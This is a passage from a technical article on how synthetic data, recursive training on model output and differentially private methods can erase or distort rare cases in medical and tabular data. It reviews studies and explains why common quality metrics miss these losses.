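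In one simple test, 40 of the 128 records in each round were fresh and real, and the rare group made up 5% of the real data. After six rounds, the generator's coverage of the rare group's typical records had fallen below half its true level in 26% of runs. That share was 52% when stronger noise affected only a quarter of the synthetic records. The rare group usually stayed about the same size overall, because noise pushed common records across its boundary while scattering its typical ones.

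Zhang and colleagues saw the same effect in small pictures of clothing. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the share of the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of its original level, a loss that counting bags alone would have missed. The size of the loss depends on the added noise and the tiny datasets, but fresh real data doesn't guarantee that rare cases keep their features.

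### Four generations of medical data

In January 2026, medical researchers posted more worrying results, based on over 800,000 pieces of synthetic data. They trained a first model on real medical data, then trained each successor only on its predecessor's output, for four generations.

**Reports and notes.** The team trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on chest X-ray reports from an American hospital. Masses, nodules and fractures eventually appeared in 0% of sampled reports. In one run with 5,000 reports per generation, the vocabulary shrank from 6,025 words to 62, and the number of different medical terms fell from 68 to 18. The team also tested discharge instructions, mixed clinical notes and 1,000 glaucoma records from a hospital in Beijing. They used a newer, larger model, Qwen3-8B, for the glaucoma records, and report that generated text became more generic regardless of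 the model.

**Describing real X-rays.** Another model wrote reports on 9,781 real chest X-rays. Each new version saw the same images but learned from the previous version's reports. By the fourth generation, the share of unique reports had fallen from 96.2% to 0.9%. The model's detection rate for fluid around the lungs fell from 83% to almost zero, and its rates for three other serious findings fell below 10%. *False reassurance*, in which a report gives the all-clear despite a critical finding, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The rate of invented findings stayed at about 20%, so the added danger came from missed findings.

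One team trained a diffusion model on 5,534 small X-ray images. Over the generations, common findings such as an enlarged heart stayed fairly stable, while pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) declined markedly. The share of male patients rose from 53% to 70%, and the patients' ages narrowed towards middle age. Classifiers trained on 5,000 synthetic X-rays had an AUC 0.13 lower for lung lesions and 0.08 lower for fractures than classifiers trained on 5,000 real ones. Adding 4,000 synthetic images to 1,000 real ones gave no consistent improvement.

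#### The physicians' corrections

Two physicians edited 100 generated discharge summaries, covering 25 patients and four model generations, until they considered them acceptable. They didn't know which generation had produced each summary. They changed 56.8% of the text even from the first model, which was trained on real summaries. They changed 65.4% of the text from the second model and an average of 87.6% from the last two.

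The deterioration is large, and the physicians agreed with each other fairly well. But the model was poor to begin with: more than half the text in its summaries needed changing, so it wasn't ready for hospital use. The study therefore can't show how quickly a good model's summaries would deteriorate.

#### Mixing, volume and filtering

The team then tried three remedies, starting with mixing real data into every generation. The table shows the results after four generations in separate tests on reports and X-rays. *Perplexity* measures how poorly a model predicts real reports, and the original model scored about 5.4. The age error is the distance between the real and synthetic age distributions.

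| Share of real data | Perplexity on real reports | Age error in X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 211.5 | 10.3 years |
| 25% | 8.2 | 10.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 | 8.6 years |
| 75% | 6.2 | 7.6 years |

Training on 25% real data prevented most of the damage to perplexity but did not improve the age distribution. The vocabulary still shrank to 43 words, compared with 62 without any real data. A developer who checked only perplexity would have thought 25% was nearly enough. The team recommends at least 50% to 75% real data, but warns that the right share may vary.

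The second remedy was to generate more synthetic data, up to five times as much by the fourth generation, but more data can't correct a generator that systematically favours typical cases. Perplexity on real reports worsened to 346.6, and the vocabulary ended at 84 words. For X-rays, image quality improved by about 10%, but 74% of the patients were male with or without the extra images.

The third remedy combined 25% real data with a filter. The filter kept the synthetic records most similar to real data and favoured unusual real records, so the rare cases came from the real data. This raised the final vocabulary from 43 to 93 words and improved image quality by 40%, almost to the level of an unfiltered mixture with 50% real data. Perplexity hardly changed. For X-rays, the filtered mixture still gave less protection than 75% real data.

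### How far to trust the medical results

The experiment is a worst case by design. Real data disappear after the first generation, nobody corrects the output, and each later model learns from only one predecessor. Most of the language models were also old or small. The basic version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, and the X-ray reporting model used Llama 2, from 2023.

The generation settings probably account for part of the loss. GPT-2 wrote its reports at a temperature of 0.7 with truncation. If 8% of reports mention a certain finding and every model learns its source data perfectly, that temperature alone cuts the share to 3% after one generation, 0.7% after two and about 0.004% after four. The X-ray reporting model used beam search, which looks for the most probable text and so also favours typical reports. Different settings might have preserved more variety.

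The paper also contradicts itself on several points:

- **Collapsed lungs:** In one place, the detection rate for a collapsed lung falls from 82% to 30%. In another, the model's detection of collapsed lungs rises from 34.2% to 95.2% of images. The second figure may include reports that say "no pneumothorax", the medical term for a collapsed lung, which would also explain why 95.2% of the reports were classed as normal.
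- **Safety score:** The overall safety score falls from 0.843 to 0.381, a decline of 55%, but the main text gives 70%.
- **Normal reports:** The share of normal reports at the start is 60% in one place and 40.1% in another.
- **False reassurance:** The wording doesn't settle whether 40.3% is a share of all reports or only of reports on patients with a critical finding.

These errors make the individual percentages unreliable, especially for collapsed lungs. But the word counts, unique reports and physicians' edits all support the general result that variety shrinks quickly when models are trained only on earlier models' output. This result doesn't establish how quickly that would happen in a hospital.

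### Is this happening in hospitals?

The effect depends on how much of the medical record AI has written. *The Slop Paradox* (Ansari, 2026) cites AI scribes that had already produced tens of thousands of clinical documents, far fewer than the 216,307 chest X-ray reports from 2011 to 2016 that the medical team drew from a single hospital. But use of these tools has grown, and neither number gives the share of new records that AI has written. Older human-written records also remain available unless developers exclude them, so the realistic case is closer to accumulation than to replacement.

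Evidence from less extreme conditions is less clear about rare cases. Ansari had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite 450 chest X-ray reports in three ways. Summaries for the medical record lost 51.4% of the clinical terms and 43.7% of the expressions of uncertainty, such as "possible". Ansari expected reports on rare conditions to lose more, but found no reliable difference between rare and common conditions. The test covered only one round of rewriting. It also counted all the clinical terms in a report, so it doesn't show whether the rare diagnosis itself survived.

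*How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) had a similar result. Across two benchmarks, the effect on rare cases was small, unstable and statistically indistinguishable from the effect on common cases, even though the synthetic clinical texts were highly repetitive, which should lead a model to learn common cases at the expense of rare ones. Severe losses can still occur in a single round. *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (2026) reports that two models for describing CT scans never mentioned fluid around the heart, although 112 scans in the test set showed it.

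AI-written text can affect later output without any retraining, because models also read the records they help to write. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) inserted unsupported possible diagnoses into real hospital records and had other models summarise them. In their main test, the inserted diagnosis reappeared in 24.6% of summaries if it was related to the patient's main illness and in 16.1% if it wasn't. The summaries almost always still described it as only a possibility, but standard quality scores didn't detect it. This loop adds false diagnoses rather than deleting true ones, and a model later trained on such records would learn from those false diagnoses.

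Doctors' corrections could interrupt both loops. The two doctors in the physicians' review rewrote most of the weakest summaries, but the experiment didn't use their corrections for training. A hospital that trained its next model on corrected summaries would give it much better data than the experiment did. The medical team doubts that doctors under time pressure would check so carefully, but its review didn't test this. A missing finding is also harder to notice than a false one, because the doctor has to know from the image or the patient what is missing from the text.

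## How the loss reaches a model trained on the data

A rare case can be missing from a synthetic file, appear at the wrong frequency or have the wrong features. Each fault affects the downstream model differently. A team can often correct a wrong frequency afterwards with one multiplication, but that doesn't fix wrong features.

### When the case is missing

A classifier gives an answer for every patient, including kinds of patient missing from its training data. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 pregnant patients in the emergency department have chest or back pain, and the four with torn aortas are among them, so the group's real risk of a torn aorta is 4%. If the synthetic file contains no pregnant patient with a torn aorta, a decision tree that puts these patients in one leaf will estimate their risk as zero and give them all the leaf's most common diagnosis, such as a strained muscle.

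Logistic regression can also estimate a risk close to zero for cases missing from its training data. It gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights to estimate the risk. If no pregnant patient in the training data has the disease, a more negative weight for pregnancy always fits the data better, so training pushes the weight towards minus infinity and the estimated risk for pregnant patients towards zero. Developers usually penalise large weights, which keeps the estimate above zero but still much too low.

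The model may still detect the pregnant patient's torn aorta if it doesn't use pregnancy as a predictor, or if her other symptoms strongly resemble those in the torn-aorta cases left in the data. A missing case does the most harm when it looks more like a common, harmless condition than like other cases of the same disease.

### When the frequency is wrong

Let π be the share of real visits with a torn aorta. By Bayes' rule,

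odds of a torn aorta given the symptoms = [p(symptoms | torn) / p(symptoms | not torn)] × [π / (1 − π)]

If the synthetic file has the right symptoms but a different share, π̃, only the last factor changes. The model's odds are then wrong by the same factor for every patient:

k = [π̃ / (1 − π̃)] ÷ [π / (1 − π)]

With 5 torn aortas in the file instead of 50, k is about 0.1. A patient with a real risk of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, but the model estimates them as 1 to 90, or a risk of 1.1%. If the hospitals scan everyone with an estimated risk above 5%, they will not scan this patient. With 5,000 torn aortas, k is about 105, and a patient with a real risk of 0.1% gets an estimate of 9.5% and is scanned unnecessarily.

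To correct the error, the team divides the model's odds by k and converts the result back to a probability. The team needs the true rate where doctors will use the model, which the hospitals could publish as a single number. The correction doesn't replace what the model would have learned about symptoms from the 45 missing patients. The error is easy to overlook because multiplying everyone's odds by the same number leaves the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUC, unchanged.

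The total number of cases can be correct even when the odds for a subgroup need correcting. If the file has 50 torn aortas but only one of those patients is pregnant, k is 1 for the file as a whole, while the odds for pregnant patients are about a quarter of what they should be. The team would have to know the true rate among pregnant patients and correct their odds separately. If the file has no pregnant patients with torn aortas, scaling can't correct the odds.

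### When the features are wrong

Wrong features change the ratio of symptom probabilities in Bayes' rule, and they change it by different amounts for different patients. In an earlier example, a generator pooled pregnant patients with other patients, so the share of pregnant patients with torn aortas who had pain between the shoulder blades fell from 75% to 24%. Suppose 75% is the true rate, and 5% of other pregnant patients have this pain. The table shows how much the symptom should multiply the odds of a torn aorta, and how much it does after training on the synthetic file:

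| Patient | Correct | Synthetic data | Synthetic data with torn aortas weighted 3.1 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain between the shoulder blades | 15 | 4.8 | 15 |
| No such pain | 0.26 | 0.80 | 2.5 |

Giving the torn-aorta cases more weight corrects the estimate for patients with the pain but makes the odds for patients without it almost ten times too high, so no single weight is right for both groups. If the synthetic symptoms don't depend on the diagnosis, both likelihood ratios are 1, and the model can only flag everyone or no one.

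### Why small groups may require memorisation

The three faults above start in the data. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a more general reason why protecting individuals makes a model worse on rare cases. A class such as "bird" consists of many *subpopulations*, such as different species photographed from different angles. Often a few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so many of the rare ones appear only once in a dataset.

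When a training set of n examples contains only one example from a subpopulation, that example may be an outlier that will almost never recur, and learning its label then brings almost no benefit. It may also come from a rare subpopulation that makes up about 1/n of all cases, and learning its label then improves accuracy on that whole subpopulation. One example isn't enough to tell which is true, but enough subpopulations are of the second kind that the best strategy is to memorise both kinds of example.

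Feldman measures memorisation by how much a record affects the model's answer on that same record:

memorisation = P(right label when the record is in the training data) − P(right label when it is not)

A model pays for the single examples that it fails to learn:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples it gets wrong)

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

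Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation, and τ₁ is the average frequency of subpopulations that appeared exactly once. One of Feldman's examples has 50,000 records, 50,000 subpopulations and ten equally common labels, and the frequency of the i-th most common subpopulation is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the records are then the only one from their subpopulation. The best possible model has an error of about 15%, and the error of a model that doesn't memorise is about 7 percentage points higher.

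Differential privacy limits memorisation directly. If the rest of the data gives no clue to an example's label, and ten labels are equally likely, a guess is right 10% of the time. Feldman proves that a differentially private model can be right at most e^ε × 10% of the time, which is 11% at ε = 0.1 and 27% at ε = 1. The limit also applies to a classifier trained on differentially private synthetic data because, as Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) explain in *Where to Intervene?*, further processing of a private output cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the real records again.

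Limiting memorisation raises error more for small groups. Feldman compares two groups with 5,000 subpopulations each, one with 50,000 records and the other with 10,000. At an ε of about 1.8, limited memorisation adds at least 1.5 percentage points to the larger group's error and at least 3.5 to the smaller group's. The added error is also about twice as high for a group with the same number of records but five times as many subpopulations. A group can therefore lose more accuracy because it is small or because its members vary more.

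#### Assumptions and objections

The argument assumes that subpopulation frequencies have a long tail, and that the learning method has no advance information about which subpopulations are common. It also assumes that learning one example helps with others from the same subpopulation, and that a model can't predict that example's label from the rest of the data. The last assumption is doubtful for some diseases. If torn aortas cause much the same symptoms in pregnant patients as in everyone else, a model can learn to recognise them in pregnant patients from the other 46 cases, without memorising any individual patient.

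The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) questions whether the result applies to typical datasets and warns that memorising can do harm when many labels are wrong. Medical records can have many wrong labels. If a doctor records a torn aorta as a heart attack, a model that memorises the record learns the mistake.

Another objection comes from experiments that made networks less able to memorise random labels, with little effect on their accuracy. Feldman replies that almost all of these networks were still memorising, because they fitted their real training labels nearly perfectly but were at most 78% accurate on new images. In the two cases where the fit was slightly short of perfect, networks that were less able to memorise were also less accurate.

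Later tests support the theory. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found that removing memorised images from the training data significantly lowered accuracy. As the theory predicts, some training images mainly affected accuracy on one similar-looking test image. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested the theory on language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised examples also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

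Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, analysed how private training causes the loss in a simple two-layer neural network. Without privacy, the network gradually memorises an unusual example over many training steps. Clipping makes each step smaller, and noise disrupts what the network has memorised so far. The resulting error on long-tailed examples is significantly higher than the overall error, and experiments on small images agreed with the analysis.

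### Group sizes can grow while accuracy falls

Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2022), in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, tested what happens to small groups when a private generator comes between the real data and the classifier. They used three generators that were popular at the time:

| Generator | Where it adds noise | Typical effect on small groups |
|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes | To the counts behind a network of relationships between variables | They grow |
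| DP-WGAN | To the training of a GAN's discriminator | Mixed |
| PATE-GAN | To the votes of several discriminators, each trained on a different part of the data | They shrink |

Their four datasets were census incomes (Adult), Texas hospital stays, the purchases of 152,369 shoppers, and handwritten digits. On the census and hospital data, they varied ε from 0.01 to 100, also ran a test without privacy, and set the smaller sex's share of the records to 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%. For each setting, they trained ten generators and drew ten synthetic files from each. They trained a logistic regression on every file and tested it on real data.

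PrivBayes made the groups more equal in size, which is the "Robin Hood" effect. PATE-GAN made small groups smaller and large groups larger, which is the "Matthew" effect. When the less common sex made up less than 10% of the census data or less than 25% of the hospital data, PATE-GAN generated almost no records for it, except at ε = 0.01. DP-WGAN kept the proportions fairly well when there were only two groups and ε was above 0.1, but did worse when there were many groups.

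Small groups generally lost more accuracy, whether the generator had enlarged or shrunk them. PrivBayes enlarges them partly by setting negative counts to zero, which creates records with almost random features. A classifier trained on its output gets more records from the group, but each is less informative. Reweighting can't fix this, because the group already has plenty of records.

Stronger privacy and smaller groups both increased the difference. Ganev and colleagues also trained private classifiers directly on the real census data. When the sexes were equally common, women lost more accuracy than men only at ε = 0.1 or below. When women made up 10% or 25% of the data, they lost more at ε = 1 or below. At 5%, they lost more at ε = 10 or below, and at 1%, they lost more even at ε = 100, where the formal privacy guarantee is practically meaningless. Of the three kinds of synthetic data,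 PrivBayes output followed this pattern most closely.

In the digit experiments, when the researchers cut the number of 8s to a tenth of its normal level, PATE-GAN produced no 8s at all, even without privacy noise. A classifier trained on that data never sees an example labelled "8", so it mislabels every real 8. In a milder test that kept a quarter of the 8s, recall also fell sharply for 2s, 5s and 9s. Ganev and colleagues suggest that this happened because those digits look like 8s. Recall might fall in the same way for a disease that resembles a rare one, even if the disease itself is common.

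The researchers had arranged the original data so that sex was unrelated to the outcome, but at ε = 0.1 and below, PATE-GAN also produced synthetic data in which the two were related. A classifier trained on that data would learn to use a person's sex to predict the outcome.

When the researchers grouped people by combinations of age, sex and race, accuracy fell for almost every group, so the large groups didn't gain at the small ones' expense. Accuracy improved for a few small groups, but their results varied so much between runs that the improvement could be chance. The study left out groups with fewer than 25 members, so it did not test anything as rare as the four pregnant patients.

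### Do correct proportions protect small groups?

Bullwinkel, Grabarz and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Fairness Impact of Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, pointed to group proportions as an explanation. For each of three datasets, they made 80 synthetic files with each of four generators, at ε from 1 to 8. For each file, they measured how much a classifier's rates of correct detections and false alarms differed between two groups.

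Three of the four generators often reduced the share of the smallest combination of group and outcome, and classifiers trained on their output tended to treat the groups less equally. On American Community Survey incomes, the gap between groups nearly doubled on average. The fourth generator, MST, kept the proportions almost exactly. Classifiers trained on its output were about as accurate and fair as those trained on real data, so Bullwinkel and colleagues suggested that MST might be the best choice in practice.

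They also tried discarding real records before training the generator, until all four combinations of group and outcome were equally common. This made the classifiers fairer with almost no loss of accuracy, but the method can't work for very rare cases. To make pregnant and other patients, with and without torn aortas, equally common, the hospitals would have to keep only 16 of their 100,000 visits, four from each combination.

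Unlike Ganev and colleagues, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that ε made little difference. Results varied more between runs at the same ε than between different values of ε. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only values from 1 to 8, which probably explains much of the disagreement, because Ganev and colleagues saw the largest effects at very strong privacy settings outside that range.

#### What newer generators change

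Two studies from 2026 make MST look much worse. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, whose tests without privacy noise showed larger errors for small groups, also tested private generators on American Community Survey records. The table shows how many points of AUC (on a scale of 0 to 100) classifiers lost at ε = 1 compared with classifiers trained on real data:

| Generator | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
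|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| PrivBayes | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| MST | 7.9 | 10.4 | 8.0 | 10.0 |

With AIM, the losses were small, but Black people, the much smaller group, lost more than white people of the same sex, as the older studies would suggest. With MST, the losses were large for everyone, and women lost more than men although the sexes were almost equally common. Removing the privacy noise hardly changed the MST results. Andrey and colleagues conclude that MST's main problem is that it is too simple to represent the relationships in the data. MST can therefore get the size of every group right and still give a classifier the wrong features to learn from.

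Giving each group its own generator often reduced errors when there was no noise, but strong privacy also limits this benefit. At ε = 1, separate generators increased the loss for Black men from 2.0 to 2.6 points with AIM and from 2.5 to 3.8 with PrivBayes. Each generator has to learn even the patterns that all groups share from its own group's records, and the noise is larger relative to a small group.

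Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested AIM and MST with three kinds of classifier, at ε from 0.05 to 20. They found that private synthetic data can reduce accuracy and widen gaps between groups. In their tests with AIM, established methods for making classifiers fairer reduced the gap in detection rates by 12 percentage points on average, but widened the gap in overall accuracy by 2 points.

Adjusting the finished classifier's answers, for example by changing its decisions in borderline cases, worked best. Reweighting the training records helped less and usually reduced accuracy somewhat. This is probably because reweighting relies on distorted records, whereas adjusting the answers can use whatever the classifier has learned. With MST, the same methods could make the groups more equal, but accuracy stayed well below the level reached with real data, even at high ε.

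Together, these results weaken the case for judging a generator by whether it keeps group proportions. They also suggest that AIM does much less damage to small groups than the generators of 2022 did. But the groups in both studies were defined by sex or race and had hundreds or thousands of members. Adjusting a classifier's answers for pregnant patients with torn aortas would require real examples, and the hospitals have only four such patients in their data.

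### Private training on health records

Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020), in *Chasing Your Long Tails*, studied medical data without any synthetic data. They trained classifiers directly on real records, using clipping and noise to protect patients, so their results show what private training alone does to rare outcomes. The table gives the AUC of logistic regressions trained on 21,877 intensive-care stays and of a neural network trained on 112,120 chest X-rays:

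| Task | No privacy | Weak privacy | Strong privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Stay longer than three days | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Diseases on chest X-rays | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Deaths were much rarer than long stays, and predictions of death worsened more than twice as much as predictions of long stays. The X-ray data included many rare diseases, and even weak privacy protection left the network no better than guessing.

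The X-ray result reflects the training method more than differential privacy itself. The weak setting had an ε of about 174,000, which allows almost any amount of memorisation, so the formal limit can't explain the collapse. The clipping and noise must have damaged training in some other way, which a better method might avoid.

The usual measures of fairness between groups barely changed, probably because the models had become poor for everyone. So Suriyakumar and colleagues also estimated how much each group of training patients helped or harmed the predictions. Without privacy, the patients who had died were the most helpful for predicting death, despite being a minority, but with privacy the survivors were the most helpful.

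For Black test patients, the most helpful group on average changed from Black patients to white patients. The estimates of how much each group helped varied greatly from one test patient to another, so this change is weak evidence. It fits the theory, though, because a private model has to rely on patterns that many patients share.

### When synthetic data beat private training

An organisation that wants a private classifier can train it on private synthetic data or train it privately on the real records. In several of Ganev and colleagues' tests, synthetic data gave the better result, even though generating it adds a step at which information can get lost.

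On the shopping data, which had 20 classes of very unequal size, classifiers trained on PrivBayes output had far higher recall than private classifiers trained on the real purchases. On the digits, recall dropped much less with training on PATE-GAN's output than with private training. On the census and hospital data, when ε was below 10, classifiers trained on PATE-GAN's output were more accurate for both sexes than private classifiers were, even though PATE-GAN had generated few records of people of the less common sex.

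Ganev and colleagues don't explain these results. The comparison slightly favours PATE-GAN, because its privacy guarantee is allowed to fail with a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the private classifier's is not allowed to fail. PrivBayes has no such allowance, so the shopping result is a fairer comparison. A plausible reason for the shopping result is that a private classifier has to learn a noisy set of weights for each of the 20 classes, whereas training a classifier on a finished synthetic file adds no further noise. The private classifiers were all one kind of logistic regression, and a better private method might have outperformed the classifiers trained on synthetic data.

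Synthetic data has a clearer advantage when a team wants to train many models. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that people can analyse a private synthetic file as often as they like without using more of the privacy budget. Each private training run uses some of the budget, so the hospitals would have to divide it among all the versions they train. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their values of ε are too low because they exclude the trial runs used to choose the settings.

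If the hospitals need only one model and have already chosen its settings, private training has an advantage because it can use the whole privacy budget to learn to recognise dangerous visits. A general-purpose generator must also use some of the budget to learn relationships unrelated to torn aortas, such as the link between a patient's age and time of arrival.

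## How to measure whether rare cases survived

Most scores for synthetic data are averages over all the records, and a rare group of 50 visits in 100,000 barely affects them. A team has to score that group separately to find out whether it survived in the synthetic data. Testing a downstream model on the group also requires records from real patients, and there may be very few of them.

### Why the usual scores barely change

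If a generator reproduces the emergency visits perfectly except that it leaves out all 50 torn aortas, the total variation distance between the real and synthetic data is 0.0005. Chance alone causes larger differences. If 20% of patients have chest pain, the shares with chest pain in two random samples of 100,000 real visits will differ by 0.0014 on average, almost three times that distance.

A common score for tables is the *propensity-score mean squared error* (pMSE). The evaluator mixes real and synthetic records and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If p̂ᵢ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that record i is synthetic, c is the true share of synthetic records and N is the total number of records, then

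pMSE = (1/N) × Σᵢ (p̂ᵢ − c)²

A classifier that can't tell the records apart gives every record a probability of c, so the pMSE is 0. With equal numbers of real and synthetic records, the maximum is 0.25. In the example, the best possible classifier identifies the 50 torn aortas as real and gives the other records probabilities close to c, so the pMSE is 50 × 0.25 / 200,000, or about 0.00006. A logistic regression with 50 predictors would average about the same pMSE on two random samples from the same real population.

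Hernandez, Osorio-Marulanda and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive evaluation framework for synthetic tabular data in health*, use the AUC of such a classifier, where 0.5 means that it does no better than guessing. The best possible AUC in the example is 0.50025. They also calculate the *pairwise correlation difference*, which averages the change in correlation over all n pairs of variables:

PCD = (1/n) × Σᵢ |real correlation of pair i − synthetic correlation of pair i|

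Even a strong symptom of a rare disease correlates only weakly with it. If 80% of patients with torn aortas have chest pain, compared with 20% of all patients, the ordinary correlation is 0.03, because nearly everyone with chest pain has something else. A file with 20 variables has 190 pairs, and 19 of them involve torn aortas. If all 19 correlations fell from 0.03 to zero, the average across all 190 pairs would change by 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1.

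For images, the usual score is the *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID). A neural network called Inception turns each image into a list of numbers, or features, and the FID compares the means (μ) and covariances (Σ) of the features in the real (r) and synthetic (s) images:

FID = |μᵣ − μₛ|² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σₛ − 2(ΣᵣΣₛ)^(1/2))

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Suppose the 50 scans of torn aortas differ from the others in one feature, by 10 standard deviations, and that feature's standard deviation is 1. Leaving them out gives an FID of about 0.0006, whereas image generators commonly score in the single digits or higher.

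Using more scores doesn't solve the problem. *Evaluating the quality of tabular synthetic data in health care* (Nanevski, Mohebi and colleagues, 2026) applied 33 metrics to 11 generators and nine datasets, and no generator was best on everything. The study also added a useful reference point by treating real training records as if they were synthetic and comparing them with held-back real records, which shows roughly what a nearly perfect file would score. But the rarest outcome its models had to predict made up 1.12% of its dataset, more than 20 times the rate of torn aortas in the example.

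Synthetic data can also resemble the original records statistically and still lead to wrong conclusions about treatment, because it can change the order of events or the relationship between cause and effect. A new German research group will spend three years developing tests for this, using records from intensive care and stroke research, according to idw's *Wie zuverlässig sind synthetische Gesundheitsdaten?* (2026).

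### Separating realism from coverage

A single score can't distinguish a file with unrealistic records from a file with missing ones. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) proposed using two numbers instead, precision and recall. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) defines *precision* as the share of generated images that are realistic and *recall* as the share of the real data's range that the generator covers. A generator with a low FID, which is a single score, can have high precision, high recall or anything in between. *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (2019) illustrates that a generator that drops a mode keeps full precision but loses recall.

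To estimate a dataset's range, the evaluator draws a ball around each record, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour in the same dataset. Then

precision = share of synthetic records inside at least one real record's ball

recall = share of real records inside at least one synthetic record's ball

*Density* and *coverage*, a later pair of measures, use only the balls around real records:

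density = (1/k) × average number of real balls that contain a synthetic record

coverage = share of real balls that contain at least one synthetic record

For example, take ten real patients with a single laboratory value. Eight common patients have the values 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8, and two rare patients have 20 and 21. A generator produces nine synthetic patients, at 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 8.5. The table shows the scores with k = 1, before and after the generator adds an absurd patient at 40:

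| Measure | Nine synthetic patients | With the patient at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 100% | 90% |
| Recall | 80% | 100% |
| Density | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Coverage | 80% | 80% |

Recall is correctly 80% at first, because two of the ten real patients have no synthetic counterpart. Adding one bad synthetic record, a patient at 40, raises it to 100%. That record's nearest neighbour is at 8.5, so its ball stretches from 8.5 to 71.5 and includes both rare patients. Coverage stays at 80% because it doesn't use balls around synthetic records.

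Coverage has a different weakness, which is that it can count any isolated group of k or fewer real patients as covered even when the generator produces nothing like them. With k = 2, the ball around the real patient at 20 extends to the patient at 8, so it also contains the synthetic patient at 8.5. The same happens with the patient at 21, and coverage rises to 100%. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) uses k = 4 for precision and recall. At that setting, coverage could count all four pregnant patients with torn aortas as covered, because each has only three others in her group and her ball therefore extends beyond it.

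*α-precision* and *β-recall* show whether a generator concentrates on typical cases. α-precision is the share of synthetic records inside the smallest region that holds a share α of the real ones. β-recall is the share of real records inside the smallest region that holds a share β of the synthetic ones. A perfect generator has an α-precision of α and a β-recall of β. If a generator draws only from the most typical 90% of patient records, its α-precision at α = 90% is 100% instead of 90%, and its β-recall at β = 100% is 90% instead of 100%.

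*Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models* (Sykes, Simon and Rabin, 2024) brings most versions of precision and recall into one framework and replaces the single pair of numbers with a curve. This helps explain known faults in the measures, but the scores still average over all records, so recall and coverage can be 99.95% even if all 50 torn aortas are missing from the synthetic data.

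The hospitals therefore have to compare real patients with torn aortas only to synthetic patients with torn aortas. Otherwise, a synthetic heart attack patient could count as covering a real patient with a torn aorta, since the two may differ in only one of 20 columns.

### Counting and scoring one group at a time

The simplest check on a rare group g is its *prevalence ratio*:

prevalence ratio = share of g in the synthetic data / share of g in the source data

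A ratio of 1 means the group has kept its true share, and 0 means it has disappeared. The ratio is unreliable when counts are small. If the generator has learned the true share of pregnant patients with torn aortas, a file of 100,000 visits will usually contain between one and eight of them, so the ratio will be between 0.25 and 2. For all patients with torn aortas, the range is about 0.74 to 1.28. The hospitals can better estimate what the generator has learned by drawing ten million synthetic visits, about 400 of which should involve pregnant patients with torn aortas.

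A correct ratio says nothing about symptoms. For that, the hospitals can use the *k-marginal score*, the main measure in a public benchmark run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It takes k variables at a time, counts the records in every combination of their values, and finds the total variation distance between the real and synthetic counts. With the distances averaged over many sets of variables,

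score = 1000 × (1 − average distance)

Leaving out all 50 torn aortas lowers the score by at most half a point. If the hospitals score only pregnant patients, leaving out their four torn aortas affects the results for at most 4 of 1,000 patients. The score falls to zero only when the hospitals restrict it to pregnant patients with torn aortas. A breakdown by group is therefore useful only if the groups are about as narrow as the set of missing cases.

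#### NIST's benchmark

*Diverse Community Data for Benchmarking Data Privacy Algorithms* (Sen, Task and colleagues, 2023) describes the benchmark, whose largest file has 27,254 real records from the American Community Survey, with 24 variables. By the time of the paper, contributors had submitted 453 synthetic or otherwise protected versions of the data, made with 33 techniques.

To make the scores easier to interpret, NIST translates them into an *equivalent subsample*. A file with an equivalent subsample of 15% is about as far from the real data as a random 15% of the real records would be. NIST also reports how many of the people with a unique combination of values appear unaltered in the protected file. These are some of the results:

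| Technique | k-marginal score | Equivalent subsample | Unique people copied exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy counts, ε = 10 | 988 | about 90% | 100% |
| Decision trees (Synthpop) | 935 | about 40% | 2.54% |
| Commercial neural network (MOSTLY AI) | 921 | about 30% | 0.03% |
| GAN (CTGAN) | 775 | about 5% | 0% |
| Private method that also removes rare combinations (PACSynth), ε = 10 | 551 | about 1% | 0.87% |
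| GAN with added noise (ADSGAN) | 121 | under 1% | 0% |

The file with the best score copied every unique person, even though its method satisfies differential privacy at ε = 10. The decision trees scored well with far less copying, but a random sample of 40% of the emergency visits would still have a 13% chance of missing all four pregnant patients.

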